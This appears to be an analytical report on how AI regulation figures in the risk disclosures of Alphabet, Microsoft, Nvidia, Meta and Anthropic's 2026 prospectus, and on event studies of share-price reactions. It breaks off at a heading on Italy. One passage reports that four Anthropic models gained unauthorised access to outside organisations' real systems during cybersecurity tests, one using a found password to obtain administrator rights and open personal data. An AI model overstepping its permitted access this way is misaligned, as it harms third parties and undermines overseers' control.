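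Microsoft also added AI companions and "digital replicas", which are AI imitations of real people, to its list of regulated areas. It warns that users may come to depend on companion systems in harmful ways. It also now names "AI model and system capabilities" among the possible sources of legal liability. This comes closer to addressing dangerous capabilities than any of the 50 reports for 2024 that the Maastricht researchers read in detail, but Microsoft doesn't say which capabilities it means.

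Some of the rules that could limit Microsoft's AI business don't mention AI models. Microsoft says it faces state and local moratoriums on infrastructure development, along with increasingly coordinated opposition from residents, officials and advocacy groups. Its 2025 passage on data centres mentioned land permits and environmental rules but no moratoriums. A county that refuses a building permit can delay the computing capacity Microsoft needs to sell AI services. Microsoft says demand already exceeds its capacity, which limits its ability to serve customers on time.

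### Nvidia worries about its customers

Nvidia publishes some AI models of its own, so AI laws can apply to it directly. By May 2026 it was warning investors that the EU AI Act may affect its ability to train, deploy or release models in the EU. It gave the same warning about state laws that took effect on 1 January 2026, without naming them, and said they may also raise its compliance costs.

Nvidia's more distinctive warning is that AI rules could delay or halt the deployment of new systems that use its products and reduce the number of new entrants and customers. If a rule is too expensive for a start-up to follow, Google may have one fewer competitor, but Nvidia loses a customer. Nvidia might make up the sale if the start-up's customers move to a larger developer that also uses its chips. It would gain less if they moved to Google, which designs many of its own.

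These warnings fill only a few sentences, while Nvidia spends about four pages on export controls. Much of that account describes what has already happened. Nvidia says the controls have effectively shut it out of the Chinese market for data centre chips and helped its competitors build up customers there. A licensing requirement imposed on its H20 chip in April 2025 led to a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

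Nvidia also describes harm from other governments' reactions to US export controls. In September 2025 China's competition regulator made a preliminary finding against Nvidia for offering weaker products in China to comply with those controls. The regulator considered this unfair to Chinese customers and a breach of the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia could face penalties in China as a result.

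Nvidia says that bills can hurt its business even if they never pass. After US lawmakers proposed mandatory features for its chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers from buying it. Alphabet cites 1,000 state bills as a sign of increasing regulation, but does not claim that any of them reduced its sales before becoming law.

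Nvidia's February 2025 10-K could not have included most of this, because the H20 requirement dates from April 2025 and the Chinese finding from that September. Nvidia has also added a warning about the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of a larger defence bill. Congress left it out of the final version that December, but Nvidia was still warning about it the following May. The bill could return, or Nvidia may be keeping the warning because it takes little effort and offers some legal protection.

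The following table compares the three companies' most important passages.

| Company and date | Laws or bills named | Main harm described | Hypothetical or actual | Dollar figure | Main change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, February 2026 | EU AI Act, California and New York frontier laws | Fines and other regulatory action | Hypothetical for AI law, actual for regulation in general | None for AI law | Added the two state laws and the count of state bills; removed Biden's executive order |
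| Microsoft, July 2026 | EU AI Act | Higher costs, limits on models in Europe, restricted access to advanced models | Hypothetical for AI law, actual for trade rules including AI export controls | None for AI law; $28.9 billion for a tax dispute | Added the warning about availability and cross-border access |
| Nvidia, May 2026 | EU AI Act, US export rules, GAIN AI Act | Fewer customers, delayed systems, loss of the Chinese market | Hypothetical for AI law, actual for export controls | None for AI law; $4.5 billion for one export restriction | Added the export measures announced since February 2025 |

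### Meta's AI plans ran into older laws

Meta's *Form 10-K* (2025), which covers 2024, has about 35 pages of risk factors, compared with about 15 each in the latest reports from Alphabet and Microsoft. Meta's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the first three months of 2026 has another 37 pages, far more than the SEC requires. Investors get a full list every quarter, but they have to find the changes themselves.

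In its 10-K for 2023, Meta warned that changes in the law could limit its ability to develop and use AI. Regulation then disrupted its plans in 2024. In June, Meta paused a plan to train its models on European users' public posts after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to wait. It resumed the plan in 2025. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the EU a forthcoming model that could handle images as well as text, because European regulation was too unpredictable.

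The law behind these delays was the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016, years before ChatGPT. Alphabet describes the same problem in its privacy section, where it says that data protection authorities are interpreting existing laws in new ways because of AI training and may require companies to notify people, obtain their consent or let them opt out. An investor who reads only what companies write about "AI law", or counts how many mention the EU AI Act, will therefore miss some of the regulation that has affected AI products most.

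Meta also differs from the other model developers in that it earned about 98% of its 2024 revenue from advertising and let others download its Llama models largely free of charge. These models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run the model on their own computers. If a government stopped Meta from releasing one, Meta would lose little direct revenue, but it could lose the help of outside programmers who improve the model, and it might have to delay features that keep people on Facebook and Instagram.

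Open weights also make a recall harder. If the European Commission asked Google to withdraw a model that runs on Google's servers, Google could switch it off for European customers. Meta could stop offering an open-weight model for download, but it could not delete the copies people already had. It isn't clear what more the Commission could require, and only companies that publish their weights face this uncertainty.

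Rules on advertising threaten Meta's revenue more directly. In April 2025 Meta told investors that changes required under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, could significantly affect its European revenue as early as the third quarter. Meta gave no amount, but it was specific about the region, cause and likely timing because the European Commission had already ruled against its advertising model and was demanding changes. None of Alphabet's or Microsoft's warnings about AI law is that precise.

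### What each company sells

Alphabet also earns most of its revenue from advertising, more than 70% in 2025. It describes its competition cases in much more detail than AI law, including courts, dates and remedies. One US court has restricted how Google distributes its services and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, whereas Alphabet has nothing comparable to report from AI law.

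Alphabet says that all 15 of its products with at least half a billion users rely on Gemini models, so a restriction on Gemini could affect search and the advertising Google sells alongside it. Alphabet does not make this connection in its passage on AI law. Investors who think AI rules threaten only Google's sales of AI subscriptions and cloud services could underestimate Alphabet's exposure.

Microsoft's concern with borders follows from its cloud business, which sells computing power and models to customers around the world. Those customers need to know that the services will continue. A foreign bank that fears Washington could cut off its access to a model may choose a local supplier, even if Washington never does so. Microsoft says that trade policies, including US controls on AI exports, have already accelerated "sovereignty initiatives" (efforts to depend less on foreign technology)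 among its international customers and partners. Alphabet, whose cloud business is smaller, warns that it may need partners to provide local services abroad and may not be able to meet "sovereign operating requirements".

Nvidia benefits when many developers build models and many companies run them. It says that open-source models promote the use of its products worldwide, and warns about rules that would stop it from supporting Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Google and Microsoft sell access to models, so free Chinese models partly compete with them. Such rules could therefore hurt Nvidia but help Google and Microsoft, which are two of its largest customers.

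Nvidia's size has also drawn questions from competition authorities, which do not work on AI law as such. Authorities in the EU, the United States, the UK, China and South Korea have asked about its chip sales, how it allocates scarce supply, and its investments in companies that develop AI models. Nvidia has so far described these inquiries as a burden but has not put a figure on any loss from them.

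### Why AI law has no dollar figure

Microsoft tells investors that the US tax authority wants another $28.9 billion from it for the years 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. It gave the same figure in 2025. In its passage on AI law, a few pages earlier, it gives no amount. The tax figure comes from formal notices the authority sent to Microsoft, and Microsoft reports no comparable demand under an AI law, so the difference doesn't show that Microsoft considers AI law the smaller risk.

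Accounting rules widen the gap because a company can record a loss only if it is probable, can be estimated, and stems from something that had already happened by the date of the accounts. Losses from a future law that would stop Microsoft from selling next year's model don't meet the last condition, however likely the law is to pass. If there were a 90% chance of such a law and it would cost Microsoft $50 billion, investors should take $45 billion off the company's value, but its accounts would show no loss. The accounts would, however, include the full cost of a lawsuit the company had agreed to settle for $10 million.

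Google's dispute with the European Commission over advertising technology shows that a company can record a charge long after investors learn of the risk. The Commission formally accused Google of breaking competition law in June 2023 and fined it €2.95 billion in September 2025. Alphabet recorded a charge of about $3.5 billion in the same quarter as the fine, more than two years after the accusation. Investors would have been wrong to treat the risk as zero until then.

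Nvidia could put a figure on the H20 restriction because it already owned the chips and had promised to buy more components, so accountants could compare what those were worth before and after the rule. The $4.5 billion is the best-measured regulatory loss among the four companies, but it excludes the sales Nvidia would have made in China in later years. Nvidia says that losing this opportunity will have a material effect on its business, though it gives no estimate in that warning.

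A company's size also affects how much a rule matters to its shareholders. Microsoft's outside shareholders held stock worth $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025. A rule that took $10 billion off Microsoft's value would cost them less than 0.3%, and the share price falls by that much on many ordinary days. For a specialised developer worth $100 billion, the same loss would be 10%. Microsoft could reasonably decide that its shareholders don't need a separate estimate, even though $10 billion would be enormous for the regulator, competitors and Microsoft's own AI teams.

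Companies may also have tactical reasons not to publish estimates. A regulator could use an estimate to judge how large a fine the company expects, and investors could sue if the estimate proved far too low. The missing figures aren't evidence of a large risk, either. Investors can't rank a company's regulatory risks by the amounts in its 10-K, because those amounts mostly reflect how far each dispute has progressed.

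### Lobbying as a missing response

Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft mentions lobbying in its passages on AI law, though the disclosure format allows companies to describe how they respond to a risk. Alphabet says it invests significant resources in developing, testing and maintaining its products to reduce harm from AI. In a passage about government demands for customer data, Microsoft says it advocates for transparency and for limits on what governments can compel it to hand over.

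Elsewhere, Microsoft warns that customers, governments, employees and others who disagree with its "public policy positions" could damage its reputation. This gives it a reason to keep quiet about those positions in a document that all of these groups can read.

Nvidia comes closest to arguing its case to investors. It calls the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration later said it would rescind, "complex and burdensome". It says the GAIN AI Act could let private citizens overturn the government's licensing decisions. It also says allegations that it respects the letter but not the spirit of the export rules are "incorrect". Alphabet does this to a lesser extent, warning that content moderation laws may restrict free expression.

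These passages are harder to interpret than an ordinary warning. Nvidia has to warn investors of real dangers, but officials and members of Congress also read its reports, and a company that wants looser export controls has a reason to stress the harm they cause. Auditors can verify that the chips went unsold. Nvidia's claim that the controls strengthen its foreign competitors may also be true, but it is the company's main argument against the policy as well as a warning to shareholders.

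Investors who want to know how these companies lobby on AI bills have to look outside the risk factors. US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report to Congress every quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which issues and bills they lobbied on. The reports do not have to state which side the company took.

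## What does Anthropic's prospectus say about governments?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on 26 October, is the first US prospectus from a company whose whole business is frontier AI. It discusses Anthropic's political work, a subject that Alphabet and Microsoft leave out of their passages on AI law. Anthropic warns that its public positions on AI safety could lead governments to treat it more harshly than its competitors, and it expects to keep taking those positions.

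Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, left the share price and the number of shares blank. The amendment added third-quarter results and text on AI safety, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic can't sell shares until the SEC declares the registration effective, and it has to keep the prospectus accurate until then, so the risk factors may change again.

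### Why the list is so long

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They fill 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Both companies wrote under the strict liability that comes with a first sale of shares, so that liability can't explain the difference. SpaceX's shorter section is more surprising because the company also has rockets and satellites to warn about.

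Still, the length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors, 50,400 in those of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and 15,600 in Meta's when it went public as Facebook in 2012. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole document and found much of it repetitive boilerplate (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

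The page counts also don't show how much either company wrote about AI law. SpaceX's shorter list doesn't mean that the group finds AI laws harmless, since xAI considered Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination harmful enough to sue over.

OpenAI is harder to compare. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, not an SEC filing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, published in July. They show an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. Accounts that become public this way come without risk factors, so readers could not learn from them what OpenAI's lawyers thought a government might do to the company.

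### New rules and fixed costs

Anthropic warns, much as Microsoft does, that new AI legislation could raise its compliance costs, limit how it develops and deploys its products, and affect when it releases models. Its finances make those effects more serious. By early November, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, according to Rijo. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's level of $17.0 billion, although revenue is growing quickly.

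Mills reports that some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements. If a rule took a model off the market, Anthropic would lose revenue but still owe much of its computing bill. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If a rule had cut that quarter's revenue by 5% and costs had stayed the same, the loss would have been about $1.4 billion. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so it could survive many such quarters, but a long ban on its best models would be a more serious threat.

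Rules on data centres could raise Anthropic's costs. The company warns that data centres have drawn public controversy over their use of land, water and power, and that regulators may respond with new requirements or charges.

Several of the government risks could materialize without a new law. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the possible return of the export controls that led to the withdrawal of two models for 19 days, starting in June. Investors may not learn of an export order until the models are withdrawn, whereas they can follow a bill through Congress for months.

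Anthropic also cites the White House's voluntary framework for early access to models. This mention is only weak evidence that refusing access would be costly, because lawyers include almost anything that might matter in a prospectus.

Competition authorities could also examine Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. These companies supply it with computing power or chips, so an order to undo a deal could leave Anthropic short of capacity and facing legal costs.

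### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has already happened, so the company can disclose actual events as well as possible risks. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to agree that the government could use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that Congress created for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to sabotage or subvert military systems.

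Courts have disagreed about whether the government could do this. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The August ruling came from California, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit, so the D.C. Circuit was deciding a separate case and did not overturn that ruling.

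Anthropic warns that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, choose another supplier or demand extra protection in their contracts. An aircraft maker with defence contracts, for example, may prefer an AI supplier that is not in a dispute with the Pentagon, even while Anthropic is winning in court. Investors would underestimate the risk if they multiplied the chance of a final defeat by the value of federal sales, because some of the lost sales would be to private customers, and a victory two years from now may not bring those customers back.

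Groups with different politics have criticised the government's conduct. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) describes a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and its allies filed against the Pentagon's actions. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to sanction frontier AI companies has few clear limits. This legal criticism also matters for valuation, because Anthropic's potential losses in a dispute like this one are uncapped, unlike the penalties under the state AI laws.

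Nolan also lists nationalisation as a political risk. The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes, which courts usually measure by market value at the time. Shareholders would probably not lose everything, but they would give up any later gains. They could also receive much less than they had paid if earlier restrictions had pushed the price down.

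### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law in the United States. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

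The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which Congress granted in 1938. As with Meta's plans in Europe, a regulator is applying an old law to a new product. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this power, but it can demand changes to the product. In 2021 an FTC settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition algorithms it had built from users' photos. An order to delete or rebuild a leading model would cost Anthropic far more than most fines.

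A deception case compares what a company has told the public with what it has done, so a developer that publishes a lot about safety gives the FTC more statements to check. More broadly, Anthropic says that regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). The California and New York laws may reduce this disadvantage because they require the other large developers to publish safety information too.

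### Another company's accident

Anthropic warns that a serious accident involving any frontier AI system, even one built by another developer, could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". Its disclosure therefore covers dangerous AI capabilities, which were missing from the reports in the Maastricht sample.

This risk is unusually hard to diversify away because a harsh response could hit Microsoft and Alphabet as well as Anthropic. It is one of the few regulatory risks in the prospectus that could raise the discount rate.

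Anthropic could also cause the accident itself. According to Mills, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

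Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophe. Shareholders would bear losses that insurers usually share in other industries, without yet knowing how the government would respond.

### The cost of asking for regulation

Anthropic says its positions, advocacy and executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from influential politicians. According to Stanciuc, it warns of possible investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also says it could face enforcement that competitors in a similar position might escape. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes the phrase "disproportionately or selectively targeted".

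The tense matters legally because Anthropic is headquartered in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit. That court allowed shareholder suits against Alphabet and Facebook to proceed because the companies had allegedly described risks as hypothetical after they had materialized. Anthropic avoids this problem by writing "have attracted".

The prospectus doesn't name President Trump, who has called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". But relations change quickly. Lansing notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended Trump's AI summit in September and had a private dinner with him beforehand. An investor can read a statute and estimate its cost, but has little basis for forecasting whether the two men will still be talking next year.

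Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies, particularly government contractors, routinely warn about changes in policy. But most contractors don't warn that their own political statements could make the government single them out, and few can cite a federal court that has agreed this already happened to them.

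Anthropic also tells investors that the measures it supports would apply to it too, and could raise its costs, limit its products or slow its growth relative to competitors. The industry-wide standards it is asking governments for would mainly cover the use of AI to speed up AI development. In Mowshowitz's reading, this is also Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its competitors if the plan fails.

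The damage to Anthropic would depend on which developers had to follow the standard. If it slowed every frontier developer equally, Anthropic would earn some of its revenue later but keep its competitive position. If it applied only to American companies, Chinese developers could catch up. Anthropic would lose the most if it followed a standard alone while Congress debated, because customers could immediately switch to a faster-moving competitor.

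If Anthropic stayed silent, it would avoid much of the political backlash, though other people could still persuade lawmakers to pass the same rules. The advocacy may also bring in revenue. Ortutay observes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety, and Lansing calls its open concern about the risks good publicity. Because risk factors describe harm, the prospectus's warning leaves out these possible benefits. Investors would need to estimate both the harm and the benefits to decide whether the advocacy makes the company worth less.

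### What the warnings commit Anthropic to

A risk factor doesn't commit a company to act, so Anthropic can warn that AI might cause a catastrophe and still build its next model as planned. The wording can also be evasive. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic discusses existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. In the central sentence, the company says that people inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but doesn't say whether it shares them. Amodei has been much blunter in public, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

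Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. About a month later, on 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. In this case the prospectus was a poor guide to the company's behavior, because Anthropic showed more restraint than a careful reader expected. If the delay is material, Anthropic has to disclose it before selling shares.

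The reply to the criticism is that a prospectus exists to inform buyers. Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told the Associated Press that companies have to set out the risks clearly so that people can decide whether to invest. By that standard, Anthropic's warnings about governments do fairly well. They name agencies, court cases and business partners, and most are specific to Anthropic. They are much less useful for estimating the size or probability of a loss.

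Federal judges may dismiss a claim that a company's forecast misled investors if specific warnings accompanied the forecast. They can do so even when the claim concerns an initial public offering, which the statutory safe harbor for forecasts doesn't cover. But someone suing Anthropic over an accident could cite the prospectus's warnings as evidence that the company had foreseen the danger.

Anthropic's corporate structure binds it more than its risk factors do. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Public shareholders who think the advocacy costs too much will have no practical way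 to stop it, so their main protection is to pay less for the shares or not buy them.

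## Do share prices respond to AI rules?

Share prices respond to some AI rules, but the clearest evidence comes from comparing groups of companies. Researchers can seldom measure a rule's effect on a single developer, because most AI laws would change the value of Alphabet or Microsoft by less than the share price moves on an ordinary day, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't have publicly traded shares yet.

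Regulatory risk can affect share prices in two ways. If a new rule lowers expected cash flows or raises the discount rate, the price should fall when investors learn about it. Researchers use event studies to test for this fall. If investors demand a premium for bearing the risk, the most exposed shares should also earn higher average returns over the following years, which researchers look for with asset-pricing tests.

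### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return investors would have expected from the movement of the market. The difference is the abnormal return. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the usual formula, known as the market model:

AR = R − α − β × R_m

R is the share's return that day and R_m is the market's. β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, as in the discount rate formula, and α is the share's average daily return after allowing for those movements. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period, the estimation window, which usually covers about a year of trading days.

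Suppose β is 1.2, α is zero, and the market falls by 1% on the day a government announces a rule. Investors would expect the share to fall by 1.2%. If it falls by 3%, the abnormal return is −1.8%, or a loss of $72 billion for a $4 trillion company.

News can leak early or take a few days to affect prices, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days to get a cumulative abnormal return. They may then average it across many companies. If the result is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, they call it significant at the 5% level, because chance alone would produce a result that extreme only about one time in twenty.

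An event study can't show that the event caused the return. *Improving Regression-based Event Study Analysis Using a Topological Machine-learning Method* (2019) points out that an abnormal return is only the market model's prediction error, and that false detections become more likely when prices fluctuate strongly. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), for example, examined 31 companies around a February 2026 event that made investors take AI agents more seriously. Trading in software services companies rose to about twice its normal level, but so did trading in the control group, which the news should have affected less, so something else was probably moving the market too.

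Anticipated news causes the opposite error, because investors don't wait for a law to pass before they trade on it. If they already think a law has probability p of passing, its passage moves the price by only the remaining part:

price change on passage = (1 − p) × full effect of the law

Suppose a law would cost a company $40 billion and investors think it is 90% likely to pass. They have already taken $36 billion off the company's value, so if the law passes, the vote removes only the last $4 billion. A researcher who studied only the day of the vote would miss nine-tenths of the cost. Including every day when the odds changed would capture more of it but would also add weeks of unrelated price movements.

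### How large an effect has to be

Large companies' share prices are too noisy for event studies to detect most regulatory costs. Suppose a $4 trillion company's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.2% a day on days without important news. A one-day effect must then exceed about 2.35% (1.96 × 1.2%), or $94 billion, to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is higher over longer windows because the noise grows with the square root of the number of days.

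| Length of window | Smallest significant effect | Effect a study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.35%, or $94 billion | 3.4%, or $134 billion |
| 3 days | 4.1%, or $163 billion | 5.8%, or $233 billion |
| 10 days | 7.4%, or $298 billion | 10.6%, or $425 billion |

If a rule cost this company $40 billion and surprised everyone, a one-day study would have only about a 13% chance of finding a significant effect. A finding of no significant reaction therefore doesn't mean that investors thought the rule was harmless.

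Fines under the EU AI Act are well below these thresholds. For a company worth ten times its yearly turnover, the maximum fine for general-purpose models is 0.3% of the company's value. Investors could price such a fine correctly without moving the share price enough for statistical tests to detect.

A fine may reduce a company's market value by more than the amount paid. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examines penalties that UK financial regulators imposed on listed companies. Beyond the payments themselves, the companies lost nearly nine times the value of the fines. These extra losses appeared when a company had harmed its customers or investors, but not when it had harmed third parties. If an AI fine revealed that a developer had misled its customers, the developer's market value could fall by much more than the fine.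 A fine for creating risks to the general public might have no such effect.

Studying more companies reduces the noise, but the reduction is smaller for AI companies because their shares tend to move together. With 25 companies, the one-day threshold drops from 2.35% to 0.47% if their abnormal returns are independent, but only to about 1.1% if the correlation between each pair is 0.2. Researchers therefore often compare companies that a rule should affect strongly with companies it should affect little. This removes much of the movement the two groups share, but it measures only the difference between them.

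### Some companies may gain from the EU AI Act

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, uses such a comparison to study the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Companies that had a deeper presence in the EU and were also hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns around the announcement. The paper's explanation is that investors value "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience of the EU's regulatory environment that helps a company deal with new rules. For example, a company that has worked with European regulators may already have lawyers and internal procedures that a competitor lacks.

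The details fit this explanation fairly well. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, on which the proposal placed most of its duties, and for companies with prior compliance experience or a stable, concentrated EU presence. Company size, general foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain the effect. Companies expanding in AI that were well established in the EU also later earned a larger share of their revenue there when their competitors were less established. This makes it less likely that the share prices moved by chance, although well-established companies might have grown in Europe without the Act.

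Companies with EU experience could have had higher returns than other companies and still lost value, for example if the proposal had lowered their value by 0.5% and that of other companies by 1%. The result shows that investors expected the Act to affect companies differently, but not whether they expected it to make AI companies as a whole worth more or less.

It also provides little evidence about frontier models, because the 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. EU lawmakers added those rules later. The press had obtained a draft about a week before the official announcement, so some investors had probably already reacted.

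European companies' own announcements provide weaker evidence. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) studied 526 AI announcements made between 2015 and 2024 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600 index. Share prices fell an average of 0.176% relative to expectations over three days. They fell less when the company described a specific technology, worked with AI specialists or made the announcement after the release of ChatGPT. References to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference.

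This doesn't show that investors ignored the Act. When a company mentions a law in an announcement about a new AI product, investors usually know about the law already, so its effect should be in the price. Companies also choose whether to mention it, and those confident of complying may be more willing to do so. The study also covers several years before the Commission proposed the Act. If, say, 50 of the 526 announcements mentioned EU rules and three-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 2%, the difference between those announcements and the rest would have to exceed about 0.6 percentage points to be significant, which is more than three times the average reaction.

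Studies of other EU laws have found reactions in both directions. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* examined American companies exposed to the EU's sustainability reporting law and found negative abnormal returns around the main steps towards its passage. It attributes the falls to higher discount rates, citing greater volatility and changes in option prices. Greater volatility alone is weak evidence of higher discount rates, because investors can diversify away volatility that affects only one company.

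Verlooy, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the EU's Digital Markets Act*, found that investors reacted positively when the EU announced its competition rules for large platforms, but their optimism faded when the platforms put the rules into practice. They suggest that investors had hoped for more competition and later worried about enforcement. Share prices may also have moved little at the later stage because investors already knew what the platforms had to do.

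### Biden's executive order

The most direct test of how share prices respond to an American AI rule uses President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025) sorted companies into five groups by how often AI vocabulary came up in their conference calls. Over the ten trading days after the order, shares in the group with the most AI talk underperformed those in the group with the least by 1.84 percentage points. The gap is statistically significant at the 5% level (t = −2.49).

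Shen ran the same test on other events. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the group with the most AI talk outperformed the group with the least by 1.49 points. There was no significant gap after Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016 or Joe Biden won it in 2020. Shen concludes that investors were responding to AI regulation rather than to politics in general.

That may be right, but the order is unlikely to explain everything that happened in those ten days. All five groups had negative abnormal returns, including −2.22% for the companies that talked about AI least. The S&P 500 rose by about 6% over the same period, partly because investors expected interest rates to stop rising, and many smaller companies lagged behind it. Shen gave every company in a group equal weight, so small companies had a large effect on the results. The companies with high AI scores were also smaller,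 less profitable and richer in cash than the others, and for those reasons could have fallen further behind.

The AI score is a rough measure, too. Shen built the vocabulary from the most distinctive words in the titles of academic AI papers, and it includes "system", "model", "analysis" and "breast cancer". A biotechnology company could therefore score highly without developing any AI. Education and insurance brokerage were among the highest-scoring industries.

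Shen's window is also awkwardly timed. It starts the day after Biden signed the order, so it leaves out the signing day, when most investors would have learned the details, and it includes ten days of other news.

Shen argues that regulation mainly worries large, established AI companies. When Shen removed the largest fifth of companies, the gap shrank from −1.84 to −1.11 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. But the two estimates have standard errors of roughly 0.7 and 0.6 points, so the change may be noise. To support the argument, Shen would need to test whether the two estimates differ, not just compare their significance.

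### Events that are harder to study

If investors had disliked Biden's order, AI companies should have gained value when Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, but no market model could separate that effect from the effects of other news. US markets were closed that day, and on the next day OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate data centre project. A week later, news about the Chinese developer DeepSeek wiped nearly $600 billion off Nvidia's value in a single day.

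California's governor vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday, 29 September 2024, one day before the deadline. He did so because he opposed standards based only on a model's size and computing power, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). He had already voiced doubts about the bill in public, and he had signed 17 other AI bills during the preceding month.

If investors thought a veto was 50% likely, the veto would have moved prices by only half of the bill's expected cost. For that move to be detectable in a $4 trillion company's share price on the Monday, the expected cost would have had to exceed 4.7% of the company's value, or $188 billion. SB 1047's fines, which started at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, could not have been nearly that large. Only the bill's effects on liability or on the release of new models could have been.

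The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 came with much less warning. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* describes how the government imposed export controls on a Friday and Anthropic then cut off public access to the model, even inside the United States. Because Anthropic was private, investors could react only through other companies' shares. If one of those companies was worth $4 trillion and owned 10% of a $1 trillion developer, a 20% fall in the developer's value would cost it $20 billion, which is only 0.5% of its own value and far below the one-day threshold. Researchers have a better chance of detecting a share price response to export controls on chips, because Nvidia's shares trade publicly and the lost sales were large.

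### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

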